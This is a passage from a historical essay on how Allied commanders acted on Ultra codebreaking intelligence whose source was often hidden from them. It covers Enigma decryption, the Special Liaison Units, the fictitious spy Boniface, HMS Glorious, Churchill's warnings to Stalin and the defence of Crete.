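# Acting on Ultra: how Allied commanders followed codebreaking intelligence whose source was hidden from them

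## What Ultra was and who was told about it

Ultra was the western Allies' name in the Second World War for intelligence obtained by breaking high-grade enemy ciphers. Most of it came from German radio messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. The work centred on Bletchley Park, an estate north-west of London and the wartime home of Britain's codebreaking organisation, the Government Code and Cypher School. A decrypt was a message the codebreakers had deciphered.

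If the Germans had suspected that anyone was reading their traffic, they could have changed their ciphers and cut off the intelligence, so the Allies told few people about Ultra. Many officers who were not told received warnings with a false source or none, and many more received orders without reasons. Ultra may therefore be a precedent for the newer problem of carrying out plans made by machines whose reasoning no one can explain. How good a precedent it is depends on what each commander knew, which popular accounts often get wrong.

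### From a German radio to an Allied headquarters

An Enigma looked like a typewriter in a wooden box. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped letters in pairs, then through three rotors whose wiring scrambled the alphabet. It returned by another route and lit a lamp under the substitute letter. A rotor turned with every keystroke, so the same letter pressed twice usually came out differently. The receiving operator typed the scrambled text into a machine with identical settings and read off the German.

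Enigma's security came from its number of possible settings. Three rotors chosen from a box of five gave 60 possible orders, each with 17,576 starting positions, and ten cables on the plugboard gave about 150 million million pairings. Together these gave roughly 159 million million million possible settings. The historian Harold Deutsch points out in *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret* that the German navy chose from eight rotors and later used four at once. Naval traffic was much harder to read.

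The codebreakers guessed at a stretch of German that a message probably contained, such as a title or a stock phrase, rather than trying the settings one by one. They then used machines called bombes, developed from a Polish design, to find settings under which the guess could be right. The Germans changed settings daily and gave each network its own schedule, which Bletchley called a key. Breaking one key let Bletchley read that network's messages for the day, but not those of other networks.

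Suppose a German headquarters sent an order by radio in 1944. A listening station took down the letters and forwarded them to Bletchley, where a section called Hut 6 looked for the day's Enigma setting. Once Hut 6 found it, clerks could decipher every message that used it. The text then went to Hut 3, which handled German army and air force decrypts. Staff there filled in letters lost in reception, translated the German, checked names and units against huge card indexes, and drafted a signal in English for the commands that needed it, with a priority from Z to ZZZZZ. A clerk enciphered the signal in an Allied system. A Special Liaison Unit (SLU), a small team attached to the receiving headquarters, deciphered and delivered it.

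The time all this took varied enormously. Deutsch gives an extreme case from the start of the war, when listeners took down a message on 26 October 1939 but the codebreakers did not find its setting until 17 January 1940. He also warns that historians will find it hard to trace messages from interception to their readers, but averages for particular keys are easier to find. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British intelligence, gives several for North Africa in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). Until midway through the battle of Gazala, which began at the end of May 1942, Bletchley read the German army's Enigma there at least a week late. From the first week of June the average delay fell to 24 hours. In July the authorities let Cairo decrypt messages in one especially useful key on the spot, a rare exception to the rules.

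Ultra also had gaps. Bletchley solved German army keys in Africa from mid-September 1941, lost them in early December, and recovered one only in mid-April 1942. When the U-boats returned to the north Atlantic in the autumn of 1942, they used a key that Bletchley could not read until December. German forces in western Europe relied on land-lines instead of radio until the end of 1943, and Hinsley finds no Ultra from them on how strong a force an invasion would meet.

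Several American officers who handled Ultra in the field complained of late and garbled signals at army headquarters, according to a postwar synthesis of field officers' reports held by the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency. SLUs there had to use one-time pads, sheets of random key that the clerks worked through by hand. A station with a cipher machine could handle at least three times the traffic with the same staff. The rule requiring pads dated from North Africa, where the enemy might have overrun an army headquarters, and it stayed in force after that danger had passed.

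### Why Hut 3 sent facts

Hut 3 limited itself to factual reporting and left others to judge what the enemy would do next. If a place name had come through damaged and an officer thought it was Dreux, he had to write "slight", "fair" or "strong indications Dreux". He put the word "Comment" before anything he added himself.

The NSA synthesis records this practice without giving the reasons, but they can be inferred. Hut 3 had the decrypts but not the commander's plans, and it lacked much of what his staff collected from prisoners, patrols and air photographs. According to the synthesis, field officers kept Bletchley poorly informed about operational plans and priorities. An estimate needed all of this information, which came together at the field headquarters or a ministry in London. At the American 12th Army Group, a special section under the head of intelligence combined Ultra with every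 other source and wrote estimates of the enemy's situation and capabilities, according to *Use of Ultra at 12th Army Group* (Murnane and Orr, 1945).

Only one of the American officers in the synthesis objected to the division of labour. Officers were more often annoyed that they could not tell where the German text stopped and Hut 3's interpretation began. Signals sometimes included a map reference without indicating whether it came from the original or was an adviser's informed guess, so the officer in the field did not know whether to accept it or check it against the ground. Even someone with full access to Ultra therefore worked from material that other people had repaired and interpreted, though he could send a query back.

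### The Special Liaison Units and the rules

Bletchley produced plenty of decrypts during the 1940 campaigns in Norway and France, but Hinsley finds that the British could not make practical use of them because they lacked secure communications and expertise. The SLUs solved this problem. They grew into a network of about 40 units, mostly British, outside the ordinary chain of command. An SLU was based at a general's headquarters and depended on it for supplies, but took its orders on Ultra from its own organisation. For the American commands in Europe, those orders came from SLU 8 at Eisenhower's headquarters. This separation let the organisation move people to wherever traffic was heaviest and kept generals from ordering a unit to relax security. It also caused friction, since SLU officers often had little idea where they stood in the local hierarchy.

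Regular deliveries came four times a day, and during operations most SLUs brought messages of the two highest priorities as soon as the signals came in. The American officer who handled Ultra signed for each message. When he had finished with it, he destroyed it or returned it to the SLU to be destroyed.

*US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a postwar survey by the United States Communications Intelligence Board, reprints the fullest surviving statement of the rules, which took effect on 1 April 1944. Headquarters below army group level could not keep original Ultra messages, and the Special Liaison Unit had to log, retrieve and destroy every copy. Recipients could not carry messages on their persons. They had to read the regulations and sign a form saying that they understood the penalties. Access belonged to the post, so an officer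 who changed jobs lost it automatically and signed again. The rules described it as "highly undesirable" to move a man with intimate knowledge of Ultra to a place where the enemy might capture him.

The regulations told commanders that they could treat Ultra as reliable, but the central rule was that they could act on it only with cover, meaning a second source, real or false, that would explain the action to the enemy. They had to camouflage any move so that the Germans could not conclude from it that they had relied on Ultra alone. They could not attack a specific target on land or at sea revealed by Ultra unless air or land reconnaissance had also gone out. A passing tactical advantage did not justify any risk to the source. When commanders briefed pilots, they could give only details that the operation required and that might have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance.

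No one could enforce these rules at every conference and in every order. According to the NSA synthesis, good security was fairly easy to achieve but perfect security was impossible, and the hardest task was to stop recipients from using Ultra directly when a battle was at stake.

### General Marshall's letter

In a letter to General Eisenhower on 15 March 1944, General George Marshall, the US Army Chief of Staff, set out the terms on which American commands joined the system. The security regulations have the same date but are a separate document, which the War Department and the British had agreed on so that both armies would follow the same rules.

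Under the letter, the British kept control of the channel through the head of the Government Code and Cypher School, who would provide and control the SLUs. Their staff would include some American officers. The Americans would also send one or more officers to each field command that received Ultra. These Ultra representatives trained at Bletchley and then worked under the command's head of intelligence. Marshall made them responsible for evaluating the material, presenting it in usable form to the commander and his authorised staff, helping to combine it with other intelligence, and advising on how to act without endangering the source. British headquarters had no such specialist, and their regular intelligence staff handled Ultra themselves.

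So an officer who knew how Bletchley worked, what kinds of errors occurred, and whom to ask helped the general interpret the decrypts.

### Three levels of knowledge

The men who led armies and army groups knew about Ultra, although many people believe that field commanders did not. Hinsley quotes General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander-in-chief in the Middle East, as saying in 1942 that without Ultra Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo", which he could not have said unless he knew the secret. The rules of April 1944, which USCIB reprints, set out who could be told as follows.

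| Headquarters | Who could receive Ultra from April 1944 |
| --- | --- |
| Allied theatre command | Commander-in-chief, chief of staff, heads of intelligence, operations and plans |
| Army group | Commander, chief of staff, heads of intelligence, operations and plans, two further intelligence officers |
| Army | Commander, chief of staff, heads of intelligence and operations |
| Corps | No one, unless the corps was operating independently and the army group commander had special authority |
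| Division and below | No one in Europe |
| Navy | Commanders-in-chief, force commanders, selected flag officers |

Air commands had a parallel list. Commanders could ask for more officers to be added, and those added included executive officers at the American Third Army and Ninth Air Force. The Admiralty ran its own Ultra service for forces at sea, because putting an SLU on every flagship was impractical.

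The line is much less clear for earlier years. The 1944 instructions cancelled the previous regulations without repeating them, so they are a poor guide to 1940 or 1941. In that period the British passed off early decrypts as reports from an invented spy, Boniface, and historians still dispute what General Bernard Freyberg was told on Crete. USCIB establishes that American and British rules were practically identical by May 1943.

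Recipients did not always read the decrypts themselves. An American who visited the Allied headquarters in Italy counted about 16 recipients at 15th Army Group, and found that very few of those outside the intelligence staff ever saw an original item. Instead, they heard a briefing at General Alexander's nine o'clock meeting after the unauthorised officers had left. Alexander could see anything he liked, but he relied on his intelligence chief to interpret it. At Fifth Army, below him, even the head of operations was not told about Ultra. Unlike other officers, recipients knew what kind of source they were relying on and could judge how far to trust it.

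Other officers, below or beside them, received the intelligence but were not told its origin. Their superiors told them that a source was reliable, or credited the information to an agent, a prisoner or a reconnaissance flight. The First French Army, which fought under the American Sixth Army Group in 1944 and 1945, is a well-documented case. The Allies barred the French from Ultra. When a decrypt bore urgently on French operations, the American officer who handled Ultra at the army group and a colleague could usually "concoct an approximately correct story" from agents' reports and air reconnaissance. The French also received the army group's general estimates, which Ultra had shaped. The Americans put the opposing German forces at about a quarter of French strength, while the French thought the Germans had four times their own strength. The French protested indignantly for about six months.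 Then, the officer reported, they began to have a fair degree of confidence in the American figures, presumably because the estimates had turned out right, since they had no access to the source.

Some commanders who were not told about Ultra received orders based on it, without the intelligence itself. When an Ultra recipient wanted such a commander to act on the information, the regulations required him to turn it into an operational order that would reveal nothing if the Germans captured or intercepted it. The order could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that Ultra had revealed. A corps commander might therefore receive an order to hold a sector or move a division without the best evidence for doing so. He could check the order against his own patrols' reports, but otherwise he had to trust the headquarters that sent it.

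Stories about generals who acted blindly on Ultra usually treat these three situations as one. Ultra recipients trusted a source they knew about, the French trusted an account of a source, and subordinates who received only an order trusted their superior.

### The silence until 1974

Ultra stayed secret for almost thirty years after the war, which affects nearly all testimony about it. Hinsley explains that until the 1970s, the men who wrote reports, histories and memoirs either did not know about Ultra or could not mention it. An author's failure to mention it is therefore not evidence that he was unaware of it. These accounts include Ultra's effects without acknowledging the cause. An official history from the 1950s may correctly record that an aircraft sighted a convoy but omit why the aircraft was there. A general's memoir may attribute to instinct a decision he made with a decrypt in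 front of him.

Contemporary papers have the same gap. Wartime rules restricted references to communications intelligence in war diaries, logs and action reports, and the SLUs destroyed the messages, though more of the senders' copies survived. Historians can therefore establish what information Ultra provided, when it reached recipients and what orders followed, but Hinsley notes that few contemporary accounts record what recipients thought of it.

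The secret became widely known in 1974, when Group Captain F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. There had been earlier leaks. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, had told much of the story a year before, but in French, and Deutsch remarks that hardly anyone in Britain or America noticed. Winterbotham had organised the SLUs, so he is a valuable witness to how they began. But he had no access to official records and wrote essentially from memory, so his claims about particular battles need checking against the files.

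Hinsley's findings cast doubt on several of Winterbotham's claims. Winterbotham wrote that a decrypted signal from General von Rundstedt persuaded Lord Gort, the British commander in France, to make for the coast and begin the evacuation from Dunkirk. Hinsley found that the British could make no practical use of decrypts in that campaign. Winterbotham also claimed that Air Chief Marshal Dowding lost his post at Fighter Command because he could not cite Ultra to defend his decisions in the Battle of Britain. Deutsch, writing before the documents were available, repeated both stories and thought the second significant, though he advised judging Ultra's part in the air battle only tentatively. Hinsley, who had the records, found no substance in claims that Ultra was of any value in that battle.

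Winterbotham's most famous story is that Churchill had clear warning of the German raid on Coventry in November 1940 and let it go ahead to protect the source. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed Hut 3's air section, wrote that Coventry never appeared in Ultra and that Churchill expected the bombers over London. Others who have studied the raid think decrypts pointed to the Midlands, or to either Coventry or Birmingham. People still cite Winterbotham's version as the standard example of the sacrifices made to keep Ultra secret.

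## Decrypts passed off as spy reports, 1940 to 1941

Hodder Education explains that the British credited their early decrypts to Boniface, a fictitious spy with a large and equally fictitious network of agents in Germany. According to Tony Sale's *The early expansion of Bletchley Park*, Bletchley sent its English translations of the decrypts to the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6), which ran Britain's spies abroad. SIS then issued them in a series marked CX, the prefix it gave to agents' reports.

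### What the rewriting removed

Nick Beale, who has worked through the surviving files for his website Ghost Bombers, finds that the 1940 reports consist of numbered paragraphs under headings such as aerodromes and personnel. Each paragraph seems to represent one decrypt, usually heavily paraphrased, with the analysts' comments and occasional jokes mixed in. The writers always pretended that a human "source" had overheard German officers talking or searched their desks.

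In one item from June 1940, the writer reported "some rather obscure talk of night fighter crews" in connection with future operations by KG 76, a German bomber wing, and added that this might refer to attacks on England. An officer reading this would picture a spy listening to a conversation, but Bletchley had deciphered a German radio message. The item does not identify the sender or the addressee. The officer also could not tell whether the Germans had been vague or bad reception had garbled the text, in which case a better copy might clear it up.

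In August Bletchley read warnings that German night fighters would operate in certain map areas. Ghost Bombers records that the report writers had to add that "Source has no information concerning these areas". The analysts probably could not yet place the German map references, but the disguise made it look as if a spy had failed to find something out. The times in the reports were also unclear. Only the compilation as a whole had a time of issue, and Beale has noticed no clear statement before mid-September that the reports used Greenwich Mean Time.

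Few decrypts from 1940 survive, so the originals can seldom be compared with the rewritten reports. But Ghost Bombers' *The HW 5 file series* prints two versions of one decrypt from May 1944, about a new type of Messerschmitt fighter collected from a workshop at Guyancourt in France.

| | Bletchley's fuller translation | The shorter signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | "Source believes" it was a particular reconnaissance squadron | "Strong indications" of the same squadron |
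| Aircraft | One Bf 109 H, with its serial number | One Me 109 H |
| Equipment | Engine, power-boosting equipment, camera, radio, pressure cabin, one gun | Nothing |
| Other aircraft | An older model handed in two days earlier | Nothing |
| Purpose | Not stated | Probably high-altitude photographic reconnaissance |

The signal contained a conclusion about the aircraft's purpose but omitted the evidence for it, the camera and pressure cabin. By 1944, the reader at least knew that the source was Ultra. In 1940, a reader who believed that a report came from a spy lacked such detail and was also misled about how reliable the rest was.

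### Did anyone believe Boniface?

Sale, the first curator of the Bletchley Park museum, says field commanders disregarded this early intelligence because no one had told them its true origin and they did not believe agents' reports. This is plausible, but Sale names no commander who did so and cites no document. Hinsley blames a lack of secure communications and expertise, which would have been a problem even if every commander had known the true source.

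Some evidence suggests the opposite. On 12 September 1940 Bletchley issued a warning, which Ghost Bombers interprets as implying concern that recipients were relying too much on decrypts. The Air Ministry took the material seriously. According to Ghost Bombers, specially selected officers were on duty at all hours to receive it from SIS by teleprinter. They passed anything of operational value to the duty group captain, who could act through the operations director or go straight to the commands. If part of a translation was doubtful, the ministry's German section could ask for the original German, a request that would make little sense if the source were a spy who had overheard a conversation.

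Some of these officers knew the secret. On 15 October 1940 Churchill received a list of Air Ministry personnel who were "in the know". It did not include Dowding at Fighter Command or the heads of Bomber and Coastal Commands. They may still have been told, since the list covered the ministry's personnel, and Beale cites a historian's view that some information from decrypts probably reached Dowding. But their absence fits a pattern in which the staff in London learned what Boniface was before the operational commanders did.

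The British dropped the disguise gradually. They told individuals the truth at different times, adopted the name Ultra in June 1941, and later built a formal system of recipients around the SLUs. In the spring of 1941, for example, Churchill sent General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East, the full translation of a decrypt about German plans in the desert instead of the usual summary or paraphrase. The message carried the prefix OL, which looked like the label of an individual spy. The International Churchill Society (2013) explains that anyone other than Wavell who saw it would assume an agent had supplied the information. Wavell knew the true source, so by then the disguise was meant to fool the people around him.

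Hut 3 kept the wording for the rest of the war. According to an American unit history reproduced by Codes and Ciphers, the staff never wrote of "messages" or "signals", only of "communications" that the source had found or seen. If radio evidence suggested that a document came from a certain German army group, they wrote that the source believed it did. The American author thought that this allegory sometimes "seemed infantile" but that it worked. Shrewd readers probably guessed that the source had something to do with codes and ciphers, but could work out nothing more.

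Disguising a decrypt as a spy's report can lead a commander to give it too little weight. Suppose, for example, that a commander thinks there is a one in ten chance that the enemy will attack tomorrow, and then reads a report that the enemy has ordered an attack. If he knows that the report is a decrypt, he might judge it 50 times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when none is. The odds of an attack then rise from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85 per cent. If he thinks that the same report comes from a spy, he might judge it only twice as likely to appear when an attack is coming. The odds then rise to 2:9, or about 18 per cent, and he may reasonably do nothing.

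Readers can come to trust an invented spy by comparing his reports with what happens, as the French later did with the American estimates. This was harder in 1940, because decrypts seldom predicted a particular attack. An officer who ignored a dubious paragraph about a squadron's engines would probably never notice that he had lost anything. The decrypts became valuable as they accumulated. Ghost Bombers lists what the Air Ministry could learn from them by August 1940, including a fairly accurate picture of how the German air force was organised and four weeks' warning that the Germans would use the Bf 110, a twin-engined fighter, as a bomber.

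People who knew the source did not always act on the intelligence either. From January 1941, decrypts first confirmed and then replaced reports by attachés and agents about the German build-up against Greece. Hinsley thinks the decrypts might have shown that no force Britain could spare from the Middle East would stop the attack. The British decided to disregard this evidence and send troops.

### HMS Glorious

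In 1940 the Admiralty ignored a warning from Bletchley even though its source was not disguised. The warning came from Hinsley, then 21, who had left Cambridge without finishing his degree and worked in the naval section in Hut 4. He could not read the messages he studied, because no one had yet broken the German navy's Enigma. He knew when each message had been sent and intercepted and on what frequency, and direction-finding stations could sometimes tell him where it came from. Working out what an enemy is doing from this kind of evidence is called traffic analysis. It differs from decryption, so this case is related to the history of Ultra but is not part of it.

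According to Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley*, which draws on Hugh Sebag-Montefiore's history of Enigma, Hinsley had worked out that the German navy used just two radio networks, one for the Baltic and one for everywhere else. In May 1940 he noticed German naval messages on previously unused frequencies and concluded that the Germans were about to move some ships from the Baltic into the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. He had a direct line to the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre, which tracked enemy ships, and passed on his conclusion, but the staff there did not see its significance.

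On the afternoon of 8 June the battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* caught the aircraft carrier HMS *Glorious* on her way home from Norway. They sank her and both her escorting destroyers, and more than 1,500 men died.

The Admiralty's officers could not check Hinsley's inference, because there was no German text to read and few of them understood his method. He also had no rank and no record that they recognised. The British Academy recounts that they had already ignored him once, when he warned of unusual activity in the Baltic just before Germany invaded Norway.

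After the sinking, Rear Admiral Jock Clayton and Commander Norman Denning had Hinsley come to London to explain traffic analysis to the centre's staff. He had long hair and wore casual clothes among men in naval uniform, and the junior officers he was supposed to teach received his ideas badly. The trouble went on for months. In a letter of 21 October, reprinted by Spartacus Educational, Hinsley's colleague Alec Dakin complained that the Admiralty's watchkeepers seemed never to have studied one of his reports. Dakin set out the argument they had failed to grasp, that a single message might be a dummy, a weather report, or news that the captain's wife had had twins, but one that Hinsley could link to others was "pretty certain to mean something". Two days later Hinsley wrote that the Admiralty's officers felt "cut out" by Bletchley and knew facts without understanding how they fitted together.

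Both letters come from one side of a quarrel, but Dakin's mentions that the Assistant Chief of the Naval Staff had by then been letting Hinsley send signals to the fleets. So a senior officer had come to trust him while the watchkeepers below still would not. The navy eventually accepted him, and he paid several long visits to the Home Fleet's flagship, where he was nicknamed "the Cardinal".

Heeding him would not necessarily have saved *Glorious*. He had predicted that ships would move out of the Baltic, but not where they would be on 8 June. The carrier had no radar and no aircraft up scouting, according to the Royal Australian Air Force, and HistoryNet calls the lack of precautions inexcusable. A general warning might have persuaded her captain to fly patrols, or the Admiralty to give her a stronger escort. The United Press Association's *Loss of Glorious* reported that Richard Stokes,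 a Labour member of Parliament, asked in the Commons that November whether the Admiralty had known that the German ships were moving. Decades later the Ministry of Defence was still broadly repeating the Admiralty's original case, and History Today's *HMS Glorious* finds the dispute between the official account and its critics largely unresolved.

### Churchill's warning to Stalin

In late March 1941 Churchill read a decrypt about German tanks on the railways of eastern Europe. Yugoslavia had just agreed to join the Axis, and the Germans, thinking the Balkans secure, had begun to move three of their five armoured divisions in Romania to southern Poland. Then a coup in Belgrade overthrew the government, and the Germans cancelled the move at once. The only reason Churchill could think of for sending so much armour to Poland was to attack the Soviet Union.

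On 3 April Churchill sent Stalin a short message setting out these movements. He attributed the report to "sure information from a trusted agent" and left Stalin to draw the conclusion. Sir Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, had just written a long letter to Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, and thought that a second, shorter message would only weaken its effect. He did not hand over Churchill's message until 19 April.

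The disguise hid the best evidence in the decrypt, which was the Germans' own orders to their divisions. Stalin instead received one sentence from a foreign government about an unnamed agent. He could hardly check the report, because the Germans had called the divisions back and a Soviet scout in southern Poland might have found nothing there.

Still, the truth probably would not have changed Stalin's mind. Britain badly needed another ally against Germany, and he suspected Churchill of trying to drag him into the war. He also rejected warnings from his own people. In mid-June his security chief, Vsevolod Merkulov, sent him a report from an agent inside the German air ministry who said that preparations were complete and that the attack could come at any time. Stalin scrawled an obscenity on it and called the man a "disinformer", even though Soviet intelligence knew who he was and where he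 worked. If Churchill had revealed the codebreaking, Stalin could have decided that the Germans had planted the messages, or that the British had invented them.

Officials in London who knew about the decrypts also drew different conclusions. For most of that spring, British intelligence staffs thought Hitler was massing troops to frighten Stalin into concessions. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which brought their assessments together, concluded only on 12 June, ten days before the invasion, that he meant to attack. The disguise may have made Churchill's warning somewhat easier for Stalin to ignore, but his distrust of Churchill and his own theory of what Hitler wanted mattered much more.

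### Kursk, 1943

The British warned Moscow again before the battle of Kursk in July 1943. On 30 April they passed on a report about the coming German offensive without revealing its source, a decrypt of a German army group's message from five days earlier. This time the Soviets were fighting beside the British, and their own reconnaissance and partisans also pointed to an attack at Kursk, where the Soviet line bulged westward and was a likely target. They prepared deep defences and waited. The British report agreed with what they already believed, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of the other evidence.

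Some writers have claimed that Britain also sent Ultra to Moscow in another disguise, through the "Lucy" spy ring in Switzerland. Soviet intelligence distrusted the ring at first but came to value it because its information kept proving accurate. Hinsley flatly denied that the British had used the ring this way. *Sonia's Radio*, a series on the blog Coldspur, reports that other writers have disputed his denial, and that the intelligence historian Nigel West considers the ring's precise source still unknown.

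Moscow also received undisguised decrypts from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley and smuggled them out in the original German. He later claimed that the Soviets trusted them because they could see the German text, with its details of units and locations. He had reason to exaggerate his importance, but if he was right, Soviet officers trusted the stolen decrypts more than the disguised version the British sent them.

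## Freyberg on Crete, May 1941

On 13 May 1941 Bletchley sent General Bernard Freyberg a long summary of the German plan to invade Crete. The writer disguised it as the contents of documents a British agent had obtained from German headquarters in Athens, although Freyberg had probably known for two weeks that such intelligence came from codebreaking. On 20 May German parachutists landed at the airfields named in the summary. By 1 June the Allies had lost the island.

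Crete's important places lay along its north coast, with airfields at Maleme in the west, Retimo in the centre and Heraklion in the east. The main port, Suda Bay, and the capital, Canea, lay between Maleme and Retimo. Freyberg, who commanded the New Zealand Division and held the Victoria Cross, had to defend them all. *Indefensible?*, an article by Stubbs, a retired RAF officer, puts Freyberg's force at 42,547 men. Many had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy equipment, and thousands had no weapons at all. With one poor road and very little transport, troops watching a beach could not easily reach an airfield once the fighting began. Freyberg therefore needed to know how much of the attack would come by air and how much by sea.

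### What Wavell told Freyberg

General Wavell gave Freyberg the command on 30 April. Freyberg's son Paul described what happened next in a letter to The Spectator, *The truth about Crete* (1991). After the day's conference, in the garden of a villa near Canea, Wavell told Freyberg about Ultra and forbade him to mention the source to anyone else on the island or to act on information that came from Ultra alone. Paul's father told him this shortly before dying in 1963. Paul also had a letter from Wavell, dated 8 May 1941, which he said confirmed the briefing.

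Other writers maintain that Freyberg never learned the true source. New Zealand Geographic's *Operation Mercury* includes him among the field commanders whom the British did not tell. Denis Lenihan (2016), in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, collects the evidence on both sides. Hinsley's official history and an internal history by Frank Birch both state that Freyberg received the material disguised as an agent's reports. Antony Beevor, the historian most critical of Freyberg's generalship, finds the son's account unconvincing. Bill Williams, Montgomery's intelligence chief, said that Freyberg used to ask him in the desert what had become of "that Foreign Office chap" in Berlin. Freyberg may have believed the man existed, or he may have been keeping up the fiction, as Wavell had ordered.

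Lenihan thinks that Wavell told Freyberg on his own initiative and did not inform London. This would explain why London took such trouble to disguise the source. Churchill wanted to send Freyberg the full decrypts, but Stewart Menzies, the head of SIS, threatened to resign because he feared the Germans might overrun a headquarters on Crete. On 10 May Churchill proposed that an officer carry the texts there by air and show them to Freyberg alone. Brigadier Eric Dorman-Smith flew from Cairo the next day. Churchill also insisted that Bletchley's air intelligence section prepare the summary and attribute it to the agent in Athens.

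The disguise therefore shows what London thought Freyberg knew. Wavell's letter is better evidence of what Freyberg actually knew, but it was in private hands, and the published accounts describe it without printing it. Ralph Bennett, who worked in Hut 3 and later wrote histories of Ultra, saw no reason to disbelieve the Freybergs. If they were right, Freyberg knew how good his source was, and the people disguising his intelligence did not realise that he knew.

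### How the messages changed

The signals carried the prefix OL, spelled out as "Orange Leonard", which Bletchley had used for its messages to the Middle East since March. Until 13 May, the signals for Crete went to Group Captain George Beamish, the senior air force officer there. On 6 May, Bletchley asked him whether Freyberg was receiving the information.

Later that night, at 23.40, Bletchley sent OL 2167, the most important message of the series. It came from a German message deciphered the same day. According to *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016), Churchill had written on his copy that he wanted the actual text transmitted. The signal gave 17 May as the probable date by which the Germans would finish their preparations, and then set out the stages of the attack:

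- Parachutists would seize Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo.
- Dive-bombers and fighters would move to Maleme and Heraklion.
- The rest of the German airborne corps would land by aircraft, with army units under its command.
- Anti-aircraft units, further troops and supplies would follow.

The signal also mentioned a "third mountain regiment" from the German 12th Army, naval escorts and sea transport, and ended with the air attack on RAF camps and anti-aircraft positions that would come before the landings. A reader could tell that the attack would begin from the air and involve ships, but not how many men would come by sea or whether the mountain troops would be among them.

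Bletchley sent a correction, OL 2168, the next morning, saying that the anti-aircraft units, further troops and supplies would go by sea, and that "three mountain regiments" was more likely than "third mountain regiment". Hut 3 was probably right about the number. *The Fall of Crete 1941* (Bliss, 2006), a New Zealand officer's defence of Freyberg, lists three full mountain regiments in the German order of battle. But the correction tripled a force whose means of transport was unclear, immediately after a sentence about ships, so a reader could easily imagine three regiments arriving on the beaches. Most of the mountain troops actually came in transport aircraft.

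That evening Freyberg's headquarters received OL 2170, an estimate by the director of intelligence based on the number of German aircraft in the area. He thought the Germans could drop 12,000 men in two flights on the first day, and suggested that ships might arrive on the second. He called this a "suggested timetable" and said his figures were maximums. Anyone reading the signals could tell his estimate from the German orders in OL 2167.

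The distinction disappeared on 12 May, the day after Dorman-Smith arrived with his update. Brigadier Stewart, Freyberg's chief of staff, issued an appreciation, a paper setting out what the enemy would probably do. According to Paul Freyberg, commanders down to battalion level received it. Stewart wrote that ships "will commence to arrive" on the third day, and that about 500 parachutists would drop in the first flight at each airfield, followed within half an hour by infantry in transport aircraft. Much of this was guesswork, and much was wrong. But he clearly considered the air a greater danger than the sea. He wrote that the German plan depended entirely on the airfields, and that any landings on beaches would be "of secondary importance".

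The disguised summary, OL 302, came next. Its first line presented everything that followed as German intentions "from operation orders issued". But Group Captain Humphreys of Bletchley had combined decrypts with estimates of German strength without marking which was which. When the summary described the 22nd Division as "probably" part of the force, Freyberg could not know whether the Germans were undecided or Bletchley was guessing. Here are the summary's main forecasts beside what happened, with figures from Lenihan and Bliss.

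| | OL 302, 13 May | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total force | 30,000 to 35,000 | About 22,000 landed by air |
| Parachutists | About 12,000 | 8,000 to 9,500 by parachute and glider, depending on the count |
| Seaborne force | 10,000 men, and about twelve ships | Two flotillas of small vessels, each with about a battalion, which the Royal Navy destroyed or drove back |
| Transport aircraft | About 600 | 520 |
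| Gliders | Probably in later flights | Carried the first troops to land |
| Army troops landed by air | Probably the 22nd Division | Mountain troops |

The mistake about the 22nd Division made the threat of a seaborne invasion look greater. OL 302 put that division among the troops who would land by aircraft, then listed three mountain regiments "in addition". In reality the aircraft were to carry the mountain regiments, and the 22nd Division took no part. Anyone who believed the summary had to assume that the mountain regiments would reach Crete some other way, most obviously by ship.

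The disguise probably encouraged this blending, because a writer presenting intelligence as a digest of captured documents could not easily show which parts came from a deciphered order and which from an Air Ministry calculation. Hut 3 also did not yet routinely label its own additions "Comment". Birch wrote that its officers failed to separate the contents of a message from their own inferences, and that this must have puzzled recipients in the Middle East.

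The numbers changed again on Crete when, on 16 May, Freyberg's headquarters sent battalions an intelligence report based on OL 302. That summary had put the whole invading force at 30,000 to 35,000 men, including those coming by sea. The report, as the official New Zealand historian Dan Davin quotes it, gave 25,000 to 35,000 airborne troops and another 10,000 by sea. The garrison was now expecting up to 45,000 Germans.

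Freyberg also missed some useful information. After OL 2170 on 7 May, Bletchley sent Cairo several messages about the coming attack, apparently without repeating them to Crete. One, on 10 May, mentioned aircraft towing gliders. Bliss counts sixteen relevant signals received before the battle, but Lenihan points out that messages addressed to Crete did not always arrive. Apart from the material Dorman-Smith brought, he can be certain of only three that reached Freyberg before or during the fighting. These were OL 302; a signal of 19 May that the attack might come the next day; and a message about ships on 21 May.

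### The gap west of Maleme

Freyberg had settled most of his dispositions before these messages reached him. In his order of 3 May, he predicted parachute landings to seize the airfields, followed by transport aircraft, and an attack on beaches near the airfields or Suda Bay. At each airfield, a third of the troops would hold the ground on or around the landing strip. The others would wait outside the area the Germans were likely to bomb first, and would then counter-attack.

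Brigadier James Hargest's 5th New Zealand Brigade defended Maleme. Lieutenant-Colonel Leslie Andrew's 22nd Battalion held the airfield and Hill 107, which overlooked it. Two more battalions to the east guarded against a landing from the sea and could support Andrew. Stubbs counts 989 men in the immediate defence of the airfield, of whom 620 belonged to Andrew's battalion. Most of the others were RAF ground crew. By this count, fewer than a tenth of the New Zealanders in the sector were at the airfield, although Freyberg's system required many of them to be in reserve.

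No one held the ground west of the Tavronitis, a nearly dry river beside the airfield. Brigadier Edward Puttick, who commanded the New Zealand Division under Freyberg, knew about the gap but said he had no troops to spare. There was a plan to fill it with Greek troops from Kastelli, about fifteen miles further west. On 13 May, according to Davin, Freyberg and Puttick decided it was too late to move them. The Greeks had little transport and would need time to dig in, and the attack might be only four days away.

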